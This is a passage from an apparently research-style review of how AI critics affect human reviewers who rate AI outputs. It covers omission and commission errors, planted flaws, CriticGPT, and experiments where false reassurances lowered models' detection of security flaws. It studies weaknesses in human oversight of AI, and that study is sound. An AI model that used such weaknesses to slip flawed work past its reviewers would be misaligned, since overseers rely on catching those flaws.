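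The order of events causes the same problem in any experiment of this kind. An omission error happens when people search less because they have an aid, and here they finish searching before the aid appears. A critic's silence could still lead someone to withdraw an objection, but that is a different and probably rarer mistake. Committing to a first answer may also make people more reluctant to change it. If so, the design would underestimate commission errors among reviewers who see the critique from the start.

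A long gap between the two judgments partly solves this, because people then have to examine the item again. Rosbach and colleagues left a two-week gap in their pathology study, so they could have looked for both errors if the software had given no advice on some images. But people sometimes change their minds on a second look regardless of the advice, so a study with a gap also needs a group that judges twice without help.

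### The limits of seeded flaws

All these measures require the experimenter to know where the flaws are, and seeded flaws may not resemble natural ones. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the AI systems caught nearly all of them. He made the task harder by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main result. In the final set, seven of the 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. He also chose errors evenly from many categories, although nobody knows how common each category is in real papers.

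Deletions may be easier for people to notice than for AI systems, but people's miss rate also depends heavily on which flaws the experimenter plants. The excess is a somewhat safer measure, but it too will be close to zero if the planted flaws are nearly impossible to see.

To measure commission errors, the experimenter has to be sure that the false flags are false. The papers Litvak used had flaws of their own, which he had not assessed, so a comment that matched none of his planted errors could still have been right. Lyell and colleagues avoided this by having doctors and pharmacists help design the cases, and by choosing the other medicines to be clearly safe. Few essays or pieces of advice allow that much certainty. If one in ten supposedly false flags is really true, and reviewers accept all of those and 20% of the rest, the experimenter will report an a of 28% instead of 20%. *Same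 Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses word puzzles, which have a known answer, but judging a puzzle is less like reviewing than judging an essay is.

It also matters how the cases without a warning are selected. In the prescribing experiment, the patients without warnings were chosen at random. A real critic gives no warning about flaws it can't detect, and as Section 1 noted, these may be harder for people to detect too. But some of the flaws a critic misses may be no harder for people than other flaws. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges are especially bad at noticing when a clinical note leaves something out. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught missing information about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of the time. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison is only a hint.

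Finally, people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. Lyell and colleagues told their students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, which probably made them more careful than usual. But no patient could be harmed, which may have made them less careful. The number of planted mistakes can also affect how careful people are. In the mammogram study that *Augmentation or erosion* describes, the suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40, and a reader who noticed several mistakes could have begun to distrust the rest.

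Mixing a few seeded items into reviewers' ordinary work would make the test less obvious. The experimenter could score only the seeded items, because nobody knows which flaws the others really contain. The experimenter would also need to remove the seeded items before anyone used the ratings for training.

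## What did the experiments with model-written critiques find?

OpenAI researchers ran two experiments in which people reviewed AI outputs with a critic's help, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024. In both, reviewers who had critiques reported more real flaws and more false ones than reviewers who worked alone. Neither experiment shows how often reviewers missed flaws that the critic hadn't flagged (the rate m from Section 3) or what share of its false flags they accepted (the rate a). The first critic is older than ChatGPT and the second was a version of GPT-4, so their error rates don't apply to current critics, but reviewers may still behave the same way.

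### Summaries with a hidden flaw

Saunders and colleagues used topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a passage. In one of their examples, the question is about the setting of a story about a quiet king whose name turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". The answer describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game.

The experiment used longer passages, of very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, to give critiques more room to help. Paid contractors listed every flaw they could find in a summary and rated it from 1 to 7, with no time limit. A model wrote some of the summaries, and a contractor wrote others honestly. The same contractor also wrote misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that was hard to spot, and wrote down the critique that a reviewer ought to make of each one. The experimenters therefore knew of at least one real flaw in every misleading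 summary.

Some reviewers worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the same model that had written the model summaries. The critiques appeared in order of the model's estimate of their helpfulness, with the estimate beside each one. Reviewers could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it, but they edited only 15% of the critiques they copied.

Reviewers who were given critiques listed about 50% more flaws. On the model-written summaries, reviewers working alone found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 78% and 4.9 for reviewers with critiques. Nobody had established the real flaws in these summaries, so it is unclear whether the lower ratings were more accurate. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, and the most common complaint was that the summary had left something out, but reviewers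 also reported a greater number of serious flaws and inaccuracies.

Reviewers who were shown the model's critiques seem to have written fewer of their own. Their lists were about 50% longer than those of unassisted reviewers, but they copied about as many critiques from the model as unassisted reviewers wrote in total, so they wrote only about half as many from scratch. Some of them probably clicked on a point they had already noticed because it was quicker than typing. Others may have stopped searching once they had a list in front of them, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

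An earlier trial compared different numbers of critiques:

| Critiques shown | Flaws listed per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.3 |

The longer list led to more criticisms but saved no time. Saunders and colleagues don't report how many of the criticisms in this trial were valid, so the table can't show whether the second four critiques helped the reviewers as much as the first four.

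### True and false criticisms

Saunders and colleagues recognised that reviewers who see many critiques might accept some bad ones, and used the misleading summaries to check for this. Each summary's writer judged whether a reviewer had found the intended flaw and whether the reviewer's other criticisms were valid. Reviewers with critiques found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers working alone. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

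The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, at 71% with critiques and 73% without. It would be easy to conclude that the critic did not lead reviewers into more false criticisms, but a steady share of a longer list is a larger number. The paper gives the valid criticisms per summary, and the rest follows approximately:

all criticisms = valid criticisms ÷ valid share

invalid criticisms = all criticisms − valid criticisms

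| Per misleading summary | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Valid criticisms (reported) | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid share (reported) | 73% | 71% |
| All criticisms (derived) | about 0.85 | about 1.35 |
| Invalid criticisms (derived) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

Reviewers with critiques made about 0.34 more valid criticisms per summary and about 0.16 more invalid ones, or roughly one extra invalid criticism for every two extra valid ones. That may be worthwhile when a summary has a serious hidden flaw, as all of these did. A sound summary has no such flaw to find, so the extra invalid criticisms would come without that benefit. Saunders and colleagues did not run a similar check on the honest summaries.

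Some of the 0.39 invalid criticisms per summary were presumably the assisted reviewers' own mistakes rather than commission errors, since reviewers working alone made about 0.23. But if assisted reviewers wrote fewer critiques from scratch, they probably made fewer mistakes of their own, and the critic could account for more than the extra 0.16. Calculating *a* would also require knowing how many false critiques reviewers saw and rejected.

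The verdicts themselves could be wrong. The people who wrote the summaries knew which flaw they had planted, but they had no special knowledge of whether there were others, and they were judging criticism of their own writing. Saunders and colleagues concede that there is no objective test of a summary's quality.

It is also unclear how many separate flaws these criticisms describe. Saunders and colleagues print a sample from another test in which the critic made five comments on a summary that used "principals" instead of "principles". Three gave the right correction, and two of those differed only by a full stop. The other two said to add an "l" and to add an "a". Those two point at a real mistake but give the wrong correction, so they count as false flags if the reviewer is judging the correction, but not if the reviewer is judging only the location. The model's own helpfulness estimates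 were much lower for the two bad corrections (0.13 and 0.15) than for the three good ones (0.58 to 0.73), so a reviewer could have used the scores to spot the bad corrections in this case.

Saunders and colleagues also report that assisted reviewers made more valid "novel" criticisms than unassisted ones, 0.24 per summary against 0.18, but the difference is smaller than the margin of error. A criticism counted as "novel" if it went beyond the flaw the summary's author had planted, so the reviewer may well have copied it from the critic. The result therefore does not show that people kept finding flaws the critic had missed.

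### CriticGPT and code

McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of Python code written by ChatGPT. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model trained on people's ratings of critiques. It quotes lines from an answer and comments on each. When it reviewed a ChatGPT answer to the file-opening task in Section 1, it correctly flagged the flawed prefix test. It also warned that opening files only for reading might create "unintended vulnerabilities", an example of what McAleese and colleagues describe as overstating an issue's severity.

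The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. They worked with two sets of bugs:

- **Inserted bugs.** A contractor edited a subtle bug into a ChatGPT answer and wrote a description of it. The contractor was also supposed to check that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.
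- **Detected bugs.** These were ChatGPT's own mistakes, taken from answers that a reviewer had already marked down with a clear explanation.

Both sets of bugs are skewed in ways that affect any estimate of omission errors. The inserted bugs are ones that critics tend to overlook. The detected bugs are natural, but they exclude every mistake the original reviewer missed, and reviewers most need help with those.

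Assisted reviewers started from a draft critique containing CriticGPT's comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added new ones. Commission errors were easier to make here than in the 2022 experiment, because reviewers adopted every comment they left alone, whereas in 2022 they had to click on a critique to adopt it. A false flag could stay in the critique because the reviewer believed it or because they hadn't checked it.

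Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same answer, without knowing which came from a person, a model or both. They scored each critique on whether it included the known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained any nitpicks or invented bugs. They also gave each one an overall rating.

CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors alone. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments when they had no AI help, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. On the detected bugs, the critiques compared as follows:

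| Written by | How comprehensive | Nitpicks and invented bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | Least | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| Reviewers with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The reviewers removed some of the bugs CriticGPT invented but didn't make its critiques noticeably more comprehensive. The critiques still contained more invented bugs than people produce alone, and this excess is probably due largely to commission errors.

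The experiments still don't give a commission rate, meaning how often people accepted false flaws. Contractors scored whether a critique contained at least one invented bug, so critiques with one false flag and with five could get the same score. The figures on kept and deleted comments don't separate true comments from false ones. The scorers could also be wrong, since they were judging unfamiliar claims about code. They agreed with each other much more often about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about its other qualities. Comprehensiveness scores have a similar weakness, because scorers can only report a missed problem if they notice it themselves.

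OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of CriticGPT, says more simply that people with its help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is how often scorers preferred the assisted reviewer's critique to the unassisted reviewer's on the detected bugs, with ties counting as half, not the share of bugs found. CriticGPT alone won 63% of its comparisons with unassisted reviewers, so the scorers' overall preferences give no evidence that adding a person improved on the critic.

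### Trading missed bugs for invented ones

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to include something false or trivial. They built a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, to control this tradeoff.

The program makes CriticGPT begin by quoting some part of the answer and samples four ways of continuing. A reward model, trained to predict contractors' ratings of critiques, scores the four. The program keeps the best two, makes CriticGPT quote another part of the answer in each, and samples four continuations of both. After four rounds it has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques of various lengths, and it picks the one with the highest value of

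reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 2.0, while another quotes five and scores 1.4 (the figures are invented). With a length bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. The developer can raise the bonus to get more flags, at the risk of more false ones, without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five quoted passages, and normally used the one that averaged four.

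Across these settings, the models' more comprehensive critiques also contained more spurious claims. Critiques by reviewers working with CriticGPT contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than equally comprehensive critiques from models alone.

The curve describes finished critiques and doesn't show what a reviewer does when the critic becomes more or less cautious. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting is best for training. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of assisted ratings at each setting and train a model on each set, which was too expensive.

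The reward model may also affect which false flags reach the reviewer. It was trained on contractors' ratings, so it should give low scores to the kinds of false claim that contractors recognised. If contractors rated a persuasive false claim highly, the reward model would not penalise similar claims during the search. Reducing the number of false flags could therefore leave a higher proportion of convincing ones, although McAleese and colleagues didn't test this.

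### Choosing the better answer

Finding more flaws is useful for training only if it leads to better ratings, and both teams had trouble showing that it did.

Saunders and colleagues first had reviewers compare summaries, and treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Human-written critiques made a single reviewer significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance. Reviewers compared summaries faster with help, but the team dropped this design because it needed much more data to detect an effect.

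McAleese and colleagues had a more reliable way to determine which answers were correct. They took difficult programming-contest problems and paired a solution that passed the official tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution. They saw one critique of each solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques didn't significantly help. The researchers suspected that the bugs were too hard for the critic, since they had sampled many solutions to find these pairs but only one critique per solution. The critic was also an early version that didn't use the search method.

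The researchers report overall accuracy, which can hide cases where the critiques made people's judgments worse (Section 3). Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people who list more bugs will also choose better answers.

### Second looks at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated "flawless".

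The two percentages cover different answers, so they don't show that the critic made reviewers four times as good at spotting bad answers. The 24% leaves out every answer in which the critic found nothing wrong. If the critic reported a problem in a quarter of all the answers rated flawless, reviewers marked down 24% of that quarter, or 6% of the total. If it reported a problem in half of them, the figure would be 12%. The paper doesn't give the share. Answers in which the critic reports a problem are also likely to be worse than average, so a second reviewer might have marked down more than 6% of them without reading the critique.

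Some of the 24% may be commission errors. The contractors had just read a claim that something was wrong, and no independent expert confirmed that claim. They didn't accept every claim, since they reported no substantial problem in the other 76% of cases, but some of those claims were probably easy to dismiss. A better comparison would have given the same flagged answers to a second group without the critiques and had experts settle the disagreements.

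The result still shows that a critic can help choose which answers to review again. McAleese and colleagues found that prioritizing answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly made contractors more likely to catch a problem and reduced the rate of invented problems. The method doesn't help with a bad answer that both the first reviewer and the critic passed, because nobody looks at it again.

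### What neither paper reports

Neither Saunders and colleagues nor McAleese and colleagues report results separately for flaws on which the critic was silent. Without this, the 2022 headline figure is compatible with very different omission rates. Reviewers with critiques found 45% of the intended flaws. Suppose that they accepted every true flag:

| If the critic flagged | Reviewers found, of the rest | Omission rate, m |
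|---|---|---|
| 20% of the intended flaws | 25 out of 80 | 69% |
| 40% of the intended flaws | 5 out of 60 | 92% |

Reviewers working alone missed 73% of all the intended flaws. In the first case, then, there is no sign that critiques made people search less. In the second case, reviewers almost never found a flaw that the critic had missed, and the excess omission could be large, but it could also be small if the unflagged flaws were much harder to see than the others.

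A researcher could probably settle this with the data the team released in 2022, which include the critiques each reviewer saw, the critiques reviewers copied and wrote, the reviewers' ratings, and the intended critique for each misleading summary. The researcher could check whether any of the model's critiques described the intended flaw, set aside the summaries where none did, and compare the reviewers who had critiques with those who worked alone. Both groups reviewed the same summaries, so the comparison would give m and m₀ for the same flaws.

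The comparison would cover only one kind of silence, because the 2022 critic always wrote something (Section 1). There might also be too few misleading summaries on which the critic missed the flaw for a precise answer. To estimate a, the researcher would have to decide which of the model's critiques were false, because Saunders and colleagues do not include their own verdicts on validity in their list of contents.

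McAleese and colleagues did not release their dataset, which is a pity because it could help test how a critic's omissions affect reviewers. If the critic caught a bug in one attempt and missed it in another, some reviewers could see the critique that includes the bug and others the one that leaves it out. Both groups would be reviewing the same bug, so its difficulty would not differ between them.

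### Later studies with human reviewers

The closest later experiment comes from software engineering. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review short Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to logic bugs. The task was much like evaluating AI outputs, although the programs were not written by AI. Developers either reviewed a program from scratch, started with a review by ChatGPT, or started with a review that described every planted issue, which the researchers presented as AI-generated. The analysis covers 24 reviews of each kind.

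Tufano and colleagues report that developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of its issues on average, but they also give mean counts of 7.1 out of 8.8, which come to 81%. Developers who received the complete review kept nearly all of the planted issues, so they rarely rejected true flags. Nobody established how many of ChatGPT's points were false, so the share kept can't be read as a commission rate.

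Developers reported a median of 50% of the planted issues, whether they had ChatGPT's review or worked from scratch. But ChatGPT's review had already listed 42% of the issues on average. If the developers who had the review kept all of these, they found only about one in seven of the issues it missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). If they kept 89%, they found a little over one in five.

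This looks like a substantial excess omission, but the arithmetic is rough because it mixes a mean with a median. The issues that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find. Tufano and colleagues have published their data, so here too a researcher could compare both groups on the unflagged issues alone.

Their record of where developers commented supports the idea that a critique steers attention. Each review covered a similar number of lines with or without AI help, but developers who started from ChatGPT's review tended to comment on the lines it had picked out. As a group, these developers covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those working from scratch. This supports the concern in Section 1 that extra reviewers offer less protection when they all read the same critique.

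The developers with ChatGPT's review reported more issues in total, an average of 11.8 against 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly unimportant. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the others that people found alone averaged 1.8, and the others that ChatGPT suggested averaged 1.6. One of the serious bugs that ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for hexadecimal (base 16). Starting from an AI review saved no time and made the developers no more confident.

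*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests AI code reviewers, still relies on a controlled study with these findings to explain how AI reviews redirect people's attention. It also describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Developers in that study acted on many automated comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and they took longer on average to close the requests. This shows that false flags are also a problem outside experiments, but measuring how often developers accepted them would require checking each comment they acted on.

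*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a trial in which some teaching assistants used suggestions from an AI system when they wrote feedback on student essays. The system tended to be stricter than they were, and several preferred this to leniency because they found it easier to check a false criticism than to find a missed problem. Some assistants who worked without the AI realised when they graded the final drafts that they had overlooked mistakes in the first drafts. The preference for strictness fits the premise that checking is easier than finding, but it is the assistants' opinion about their own work, and people seldom discover the false criticisms they accepted.

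*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes experiments in which people judged critiques of critiques. It suggests that this helped partly by shifting people's attention from specific details to more general principles of evaluation. That shift could make a long dispute easier to judge, but it could also make an omission error more likely when the unflagged flaw is a small detail, such as the missing slash in a prefix test.

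In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied forms of help other than critiques. They asked 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to a GPT-4 model that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident even in the incorrect ones. Jain and colleagues found that fact-checkers who saw an AI system's mistaken verdicts, together with its evidence and reasoning, did worse than with no help.

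## Do reviewers miss more when the critic is silent?

Reviewers probably do miss more when the critic is silent. In the flight simulator and the prescribing experiment, students whose aid left out a problem missed it far more often than students who had no aid. The experiments on critiques in Section 4 did not include this comparison, so the other evidence comes from related tasks and is less clear.

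### How silence can lead to a miss

Suppose a critic reads the file-opening function from Section 1 and comments only on the open file. The reviewer might then miss the flawed prefix test for several reasons. They might read the whole function more quickly because a critic has already been over it. They might study the last line, which the critic flagged, and only glance at the others. They might also stop early after confirming one flaw, feeling that the job is done. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. Finding one abnormality on a scan can make them less likely to find a second. Or the reviewer might assume the critic would have mentioned the prefix test if anything were wrong with it.

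A reviewer who trusts the silence infers that the code is fine, which is sensible if the critic rarely misses anything. The other three are habits of attention, and they could cause misses even in a reviewer who thinks poorly of the critic.

Counting misses cannot tell these causes apart. An experimenter would have to keep the unflagged flaw the same and change what surrounds it:

| Possible cause | What the experimenter changes | Result that would point to it |
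|---|---|---|
| Searching less | Promises some reviewers a critique after their first read | They read faster and miss more before any critique appears |
| Searching near the flag | Moves the flag closer to the unflagged flaw or further away | Misses rise with distance |
| Stopping early | Puts either a true flag or an obviously false one in the same place | More misses after the true flag |
| Trusting the silence | Tells reviewers that the critic read only the first half of the answer | Extra misses in the first half but not in the second |

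A record of which lines reviewers had on screen, and for how long, would help with all four.

The existing experiments narrow down the explanations a little. In the flight simulator, each event stood alone, so the students who missed unannounced events had no nearby flag to distract them and no confirmed flaw that could have led them to stop looking. They must have checked less or taken the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong. Tufano and colleagues found that developers with ChatGPT's review tended to comment on the lines it had picked out. This is consistent with searching near the flag, though the developers may also have read lines they didn't comment on.

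### Teams checking social science papers

One experiment found that people with AI help reported fewer major errors, meaning errors that could in theory affect a paper's claims. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code and data, and propose two further statistical checks. The organisers already knew of errors in the papers that they had not made public, such as incorrectly merged datasets and code that did not match the article's description.

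The 33 human-only teams could not use AI. The 35 AI-assisted teams used ChatGPT however they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, the data or the code themselves. The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

| Average per team | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
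|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Minutes to reproduce the results | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minutes to first major error | 111 | 130 | 153 |

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams. After adjusting for differences such as team size and skill, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that assisted teams found 1.02 fewer major errors per team (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74). Assisted teams found more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

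Teams varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation for major errors among human-only teams was 2.57, well above their mean, so a few teams must have found many. Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than all the other groups and may account for much of the overall gap.

Brodeur and colleagues found a weaker result on another measure in the same experiment, the share of known errors that each team missed. The average was about 85%. AI-assisted teams missed 4 percentage points more than human-only teams, but the confidence interval runs from 5 points fewer to 14 points more, so there is no clear excess. This share is closer to an omission rate than the count of major errors is, but it doesn't separate major errors from minor ones. Human-only teams also missed nearly 80% of the known errors, which left little room for an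 increase.

### Was it the silence or the time spent on ChatGPT?

The assisted teams may have found fewer major errors because ChatGPT didn't mention them, or because the teams spent time writing prompts and reading replies that they would otherwise have spent reading code.

The timings give little support to the idea that assisted teams lost time. Teams were told to reproduce the results before looking for errors, and assisted teams took only 11 minutes longer to do this, out of seven hours. They found their first major error about 20 minutes later than human-only teams. Neither difference was significant. Assisted teams that sent more prompts also found more errors, the opposite of what we would expect if prompting left less time to find them. That difference wasn't significant either, and the teams that sent more prompts may have been keener. In focus groups afterwards, assisted participants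 said ChatGPT had sped things up.

However, assisted teams with more experience of AI tended to find errors faster, so some of the other assisted teams may have lost time learning to use the AI. Brodeur and colleagues don't report how long each team spent looking for errors, which would be the most useful figure.

Silence is a plausible cause because ChatGPT was poor at finding these errors. AI-led teams depended on it almost entirely and missed about nine in ten of the known errors. If an assisted team asked it to check the code, it probably wouldn't have mentioned most of them. But the published results don't show how often teams asked, or what they did when a reply missed an error. Unlike a critic, ChatGPT also comments only when someone asks, so its silence about code a team never asked about was no evidence of whether that code was correct.

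Assisted and human-only teams found almost exactly the same number of errors in data preparation. The assisted teams found about 0.60 fewer errors per team in the regressions and 0.34 fewer mismatches between a printed figure and the code's output. Neither difference was significant at the 5% level, but a general shortage of time would probably have reduced all three counts. Perhaps teams let ChatGPT explain the regressions and then compared the code with the article less carefully.

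Brodeur and colleagues raise a different possibility, that people without AI tried harder. Participants knew whether their team had AI. Researchers with strong coding skills may have wanted to show what they could do unaided, while assisted teams may have left some of the responsibility to ChatGPT. Assisted teams also reported about 0.36 fewer false errors each than unassisted teams. That difference could be chance, but it would be consistent with assisted teams searching less.

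The chat transcripts, which Brodeur and colleagues have made public, could settle some of this. For each known major error, a researcher could check whether the team asked ChatGPT about the relevant code and whether the reply mentioned the error. If ChatGPT's silence misled teams, those that asked and got no warning should have missed the error more often than human-only teams did. If teams instead missed errors because they lost time, misses should be just as common among those that never asked about the code. The teams chose their own questions, so this comparison would be weaker evidence than an experiment.

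### When objecting takes extra work

Whether people report a flaw also depends on how much work reporting it takes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from companies' greenhouse gas reports. For each table, workers saw a value "according to the AI" and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves. Everyone saw the same ten tables. The scores cover the last seven, four with a wrong value and three with a correct one.

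The workers in this experiment reviewed values suggested by an AI and had no critic to help them, so accepting a wrong value is not an omission error in the sense used here. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions. It is still useful because it tests what makes people accept an output with a flaw that nobody has pointed out.

Half the workers only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while the others also had to type in the right one. Having to type corrections made workers object less often, so they accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer correct ones. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for the workers' characteristics and time on the task.

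In the signal detection terms of Section 3, the extra work raised the workers' criterion. Because three values were correct and four were wrong, a two-point gain in accuracy means false objections fell by at least about five points, and by more if misses rose. Some workers may have withdrawn an objection when they couldn't find a better value. On one table, 79% of workers rejected a technically correct value because judging it required specialist knowledge of how companies report emissions from electricity.

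Critic interfaces can create a similar imbalance. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers could copy an AI critique with one click but had to type their own. If typing discourages objections, reviewers may have noticed some of the flaws they appeared to miss and not bothered to write them down.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Beck and colleagues surveyed people about AI and automation, and a week later 1,230 of them checked the tables. Those who were more favourable to AI accepted more wrong values and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for demographics and time spent, but they couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else may explain it. Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, could miss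 more errors when they evaluate AI systems.

The type of error made a large difference too. Workers caught 82% of spelling mistakes such as confused digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of values that broke the definitions in the instructions.

A suggested value carries some reassurance that it is correct, and language models seem to accept reassurance more readily than warnings. *Trusting the Tool* tested models that audited C and C++ functions for security flaws using notes from a code-analysis program, some of them deliberately falsified. False notes that a safety check was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, apparently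 because the models looked for the check and found it. A replication on seven new models found the same difference on average, although neither kind of false note had much effect on one of them. When asked to verify each claim separately, one model refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false warnings, so it was mostly able to check the reassurances but had not done so. These reassurances are more like a critic saying "no problems found" than like silence, and people may not respond as the models did.

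### Why misses may rise as critics improve

A better critic leaves fewer flaws unflagged, but reviewers may miss a larger share of those flaws. According to the theory of reliance in Section 2, a better critic's silence is stronger evidence that the output has no flaws, so a reviewer with limited time has good reason to search less.

Take an invented batch of 1,000 answers, of which 300 contain one flaw each. The critic never gives a false flag, and reviewers accept every true one. When the critic is silent, a reviewer can spend ten minutes searching, which uncovers an existing flaw half the time. Catching a flaw is worth 200 minutes of reviewing time. A search is then worthwhile only if

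P(flaw | silence) × ½ × 200 > 10

or in words, if more than 10% of the answers on which the critic is silent are flawed.

| Critic's recall | Unflagged flaws | Silent cases with a flaw | Worth searching? | Flaws passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 300 | 30% | Yes | 150 |
| 50% | 150 | 17.6% | Yes | 75 |
| 70% | 90 | 11.4% | Yes | 45 |
| 75% | 75 | 9.7% | No | 75 |
| 90% | 30 | 4.1% | No | 30 |

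When the critic's recall improves from 70% to 75%, the reviewer stops searching. The omission rate jumps from 50% to 100%, and the number of flaws passed rises from 45 to 75, as many as with a critic that flags only half of the flaws. Stopping makes sense by the reviewer's own accounting, because searching the 775 silent cases would take 7,750 minutes and catch flaws worth 7,500 minutes. But if a missed flaw does more harm to the developer than to the reviewer, the reviewer will stop searching too soon. Real reviewers would not all stop at the same point, so the change would be more gradual than in the table.

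Reviewers can also miss more flaws simply because flaws are rare, without reasoning about the critic. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything tend to answer "nothing there" more readily.

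Researchers have disagreed about how many of these misses are real failures to see the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their previous answer, and the effect largely vanished. They concluded that many of the misses were hasty key presses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave people the same chance in a simulated baggage search, and they still missed many rare targets. Hasty key presses shouldn't matter much to a reviewer who spends several minutes on an answer. Reading code is very different from scanning an image, so the percentages may not carry over.

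If critics do cause a low-prevalence effect, excess omission becomes harder to interpret. With a recall of 90%, only about 4% of the answers on which the critic is silent contain a flaw. The comparison group judges the same flaws, but in a batch where 30% of the answers are flawed. Part of the excess could therefore come from the rarity of flaws rather than from reviewers' beliefs about the critic. To test this, an experimenter could add a group that sees only the answers on which the critic was silent and doesn't know that a critic exists. If that group missed as many flaws as the reviewers who had the critic, rarity would be enough to explain the excess.

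People may also put in less effort when they have a better aid. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in a working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, gave some of them AI recommendations, and randomly varied how accurate the recommendations were. Recruiters with the more accurate AI spent less time on the applications, were more likely to follow its recommendations automatically, and judged the applicants less accurately than recruiters with the less accurate AI. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Because the AI made recommendations, the experiment does not measure what happens when an aid is silent.

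Beck and colleagues found no such effect of early reliability. The first three values were all correct for half their workers and all wrong for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how many wrong values people accepted later. The researchers had expected it to matter, and they cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021) in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Three values may be too few to change anyone's habits, and a reviewer who works with the same critic for months has much longer to form an opinion of it.

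## Do reviewers accept flaws that are not there?

Reviewers do accept flaws that are not there, although nobody has measured how often they do so with written critiques. Students in the flight simulator followed 65% of the wrong directives, and students in the prescribing experiment followed 64% of the false warnings. Reviewers of summaries also made more invalid criticisms when they had critiques to copy from (Section 4).

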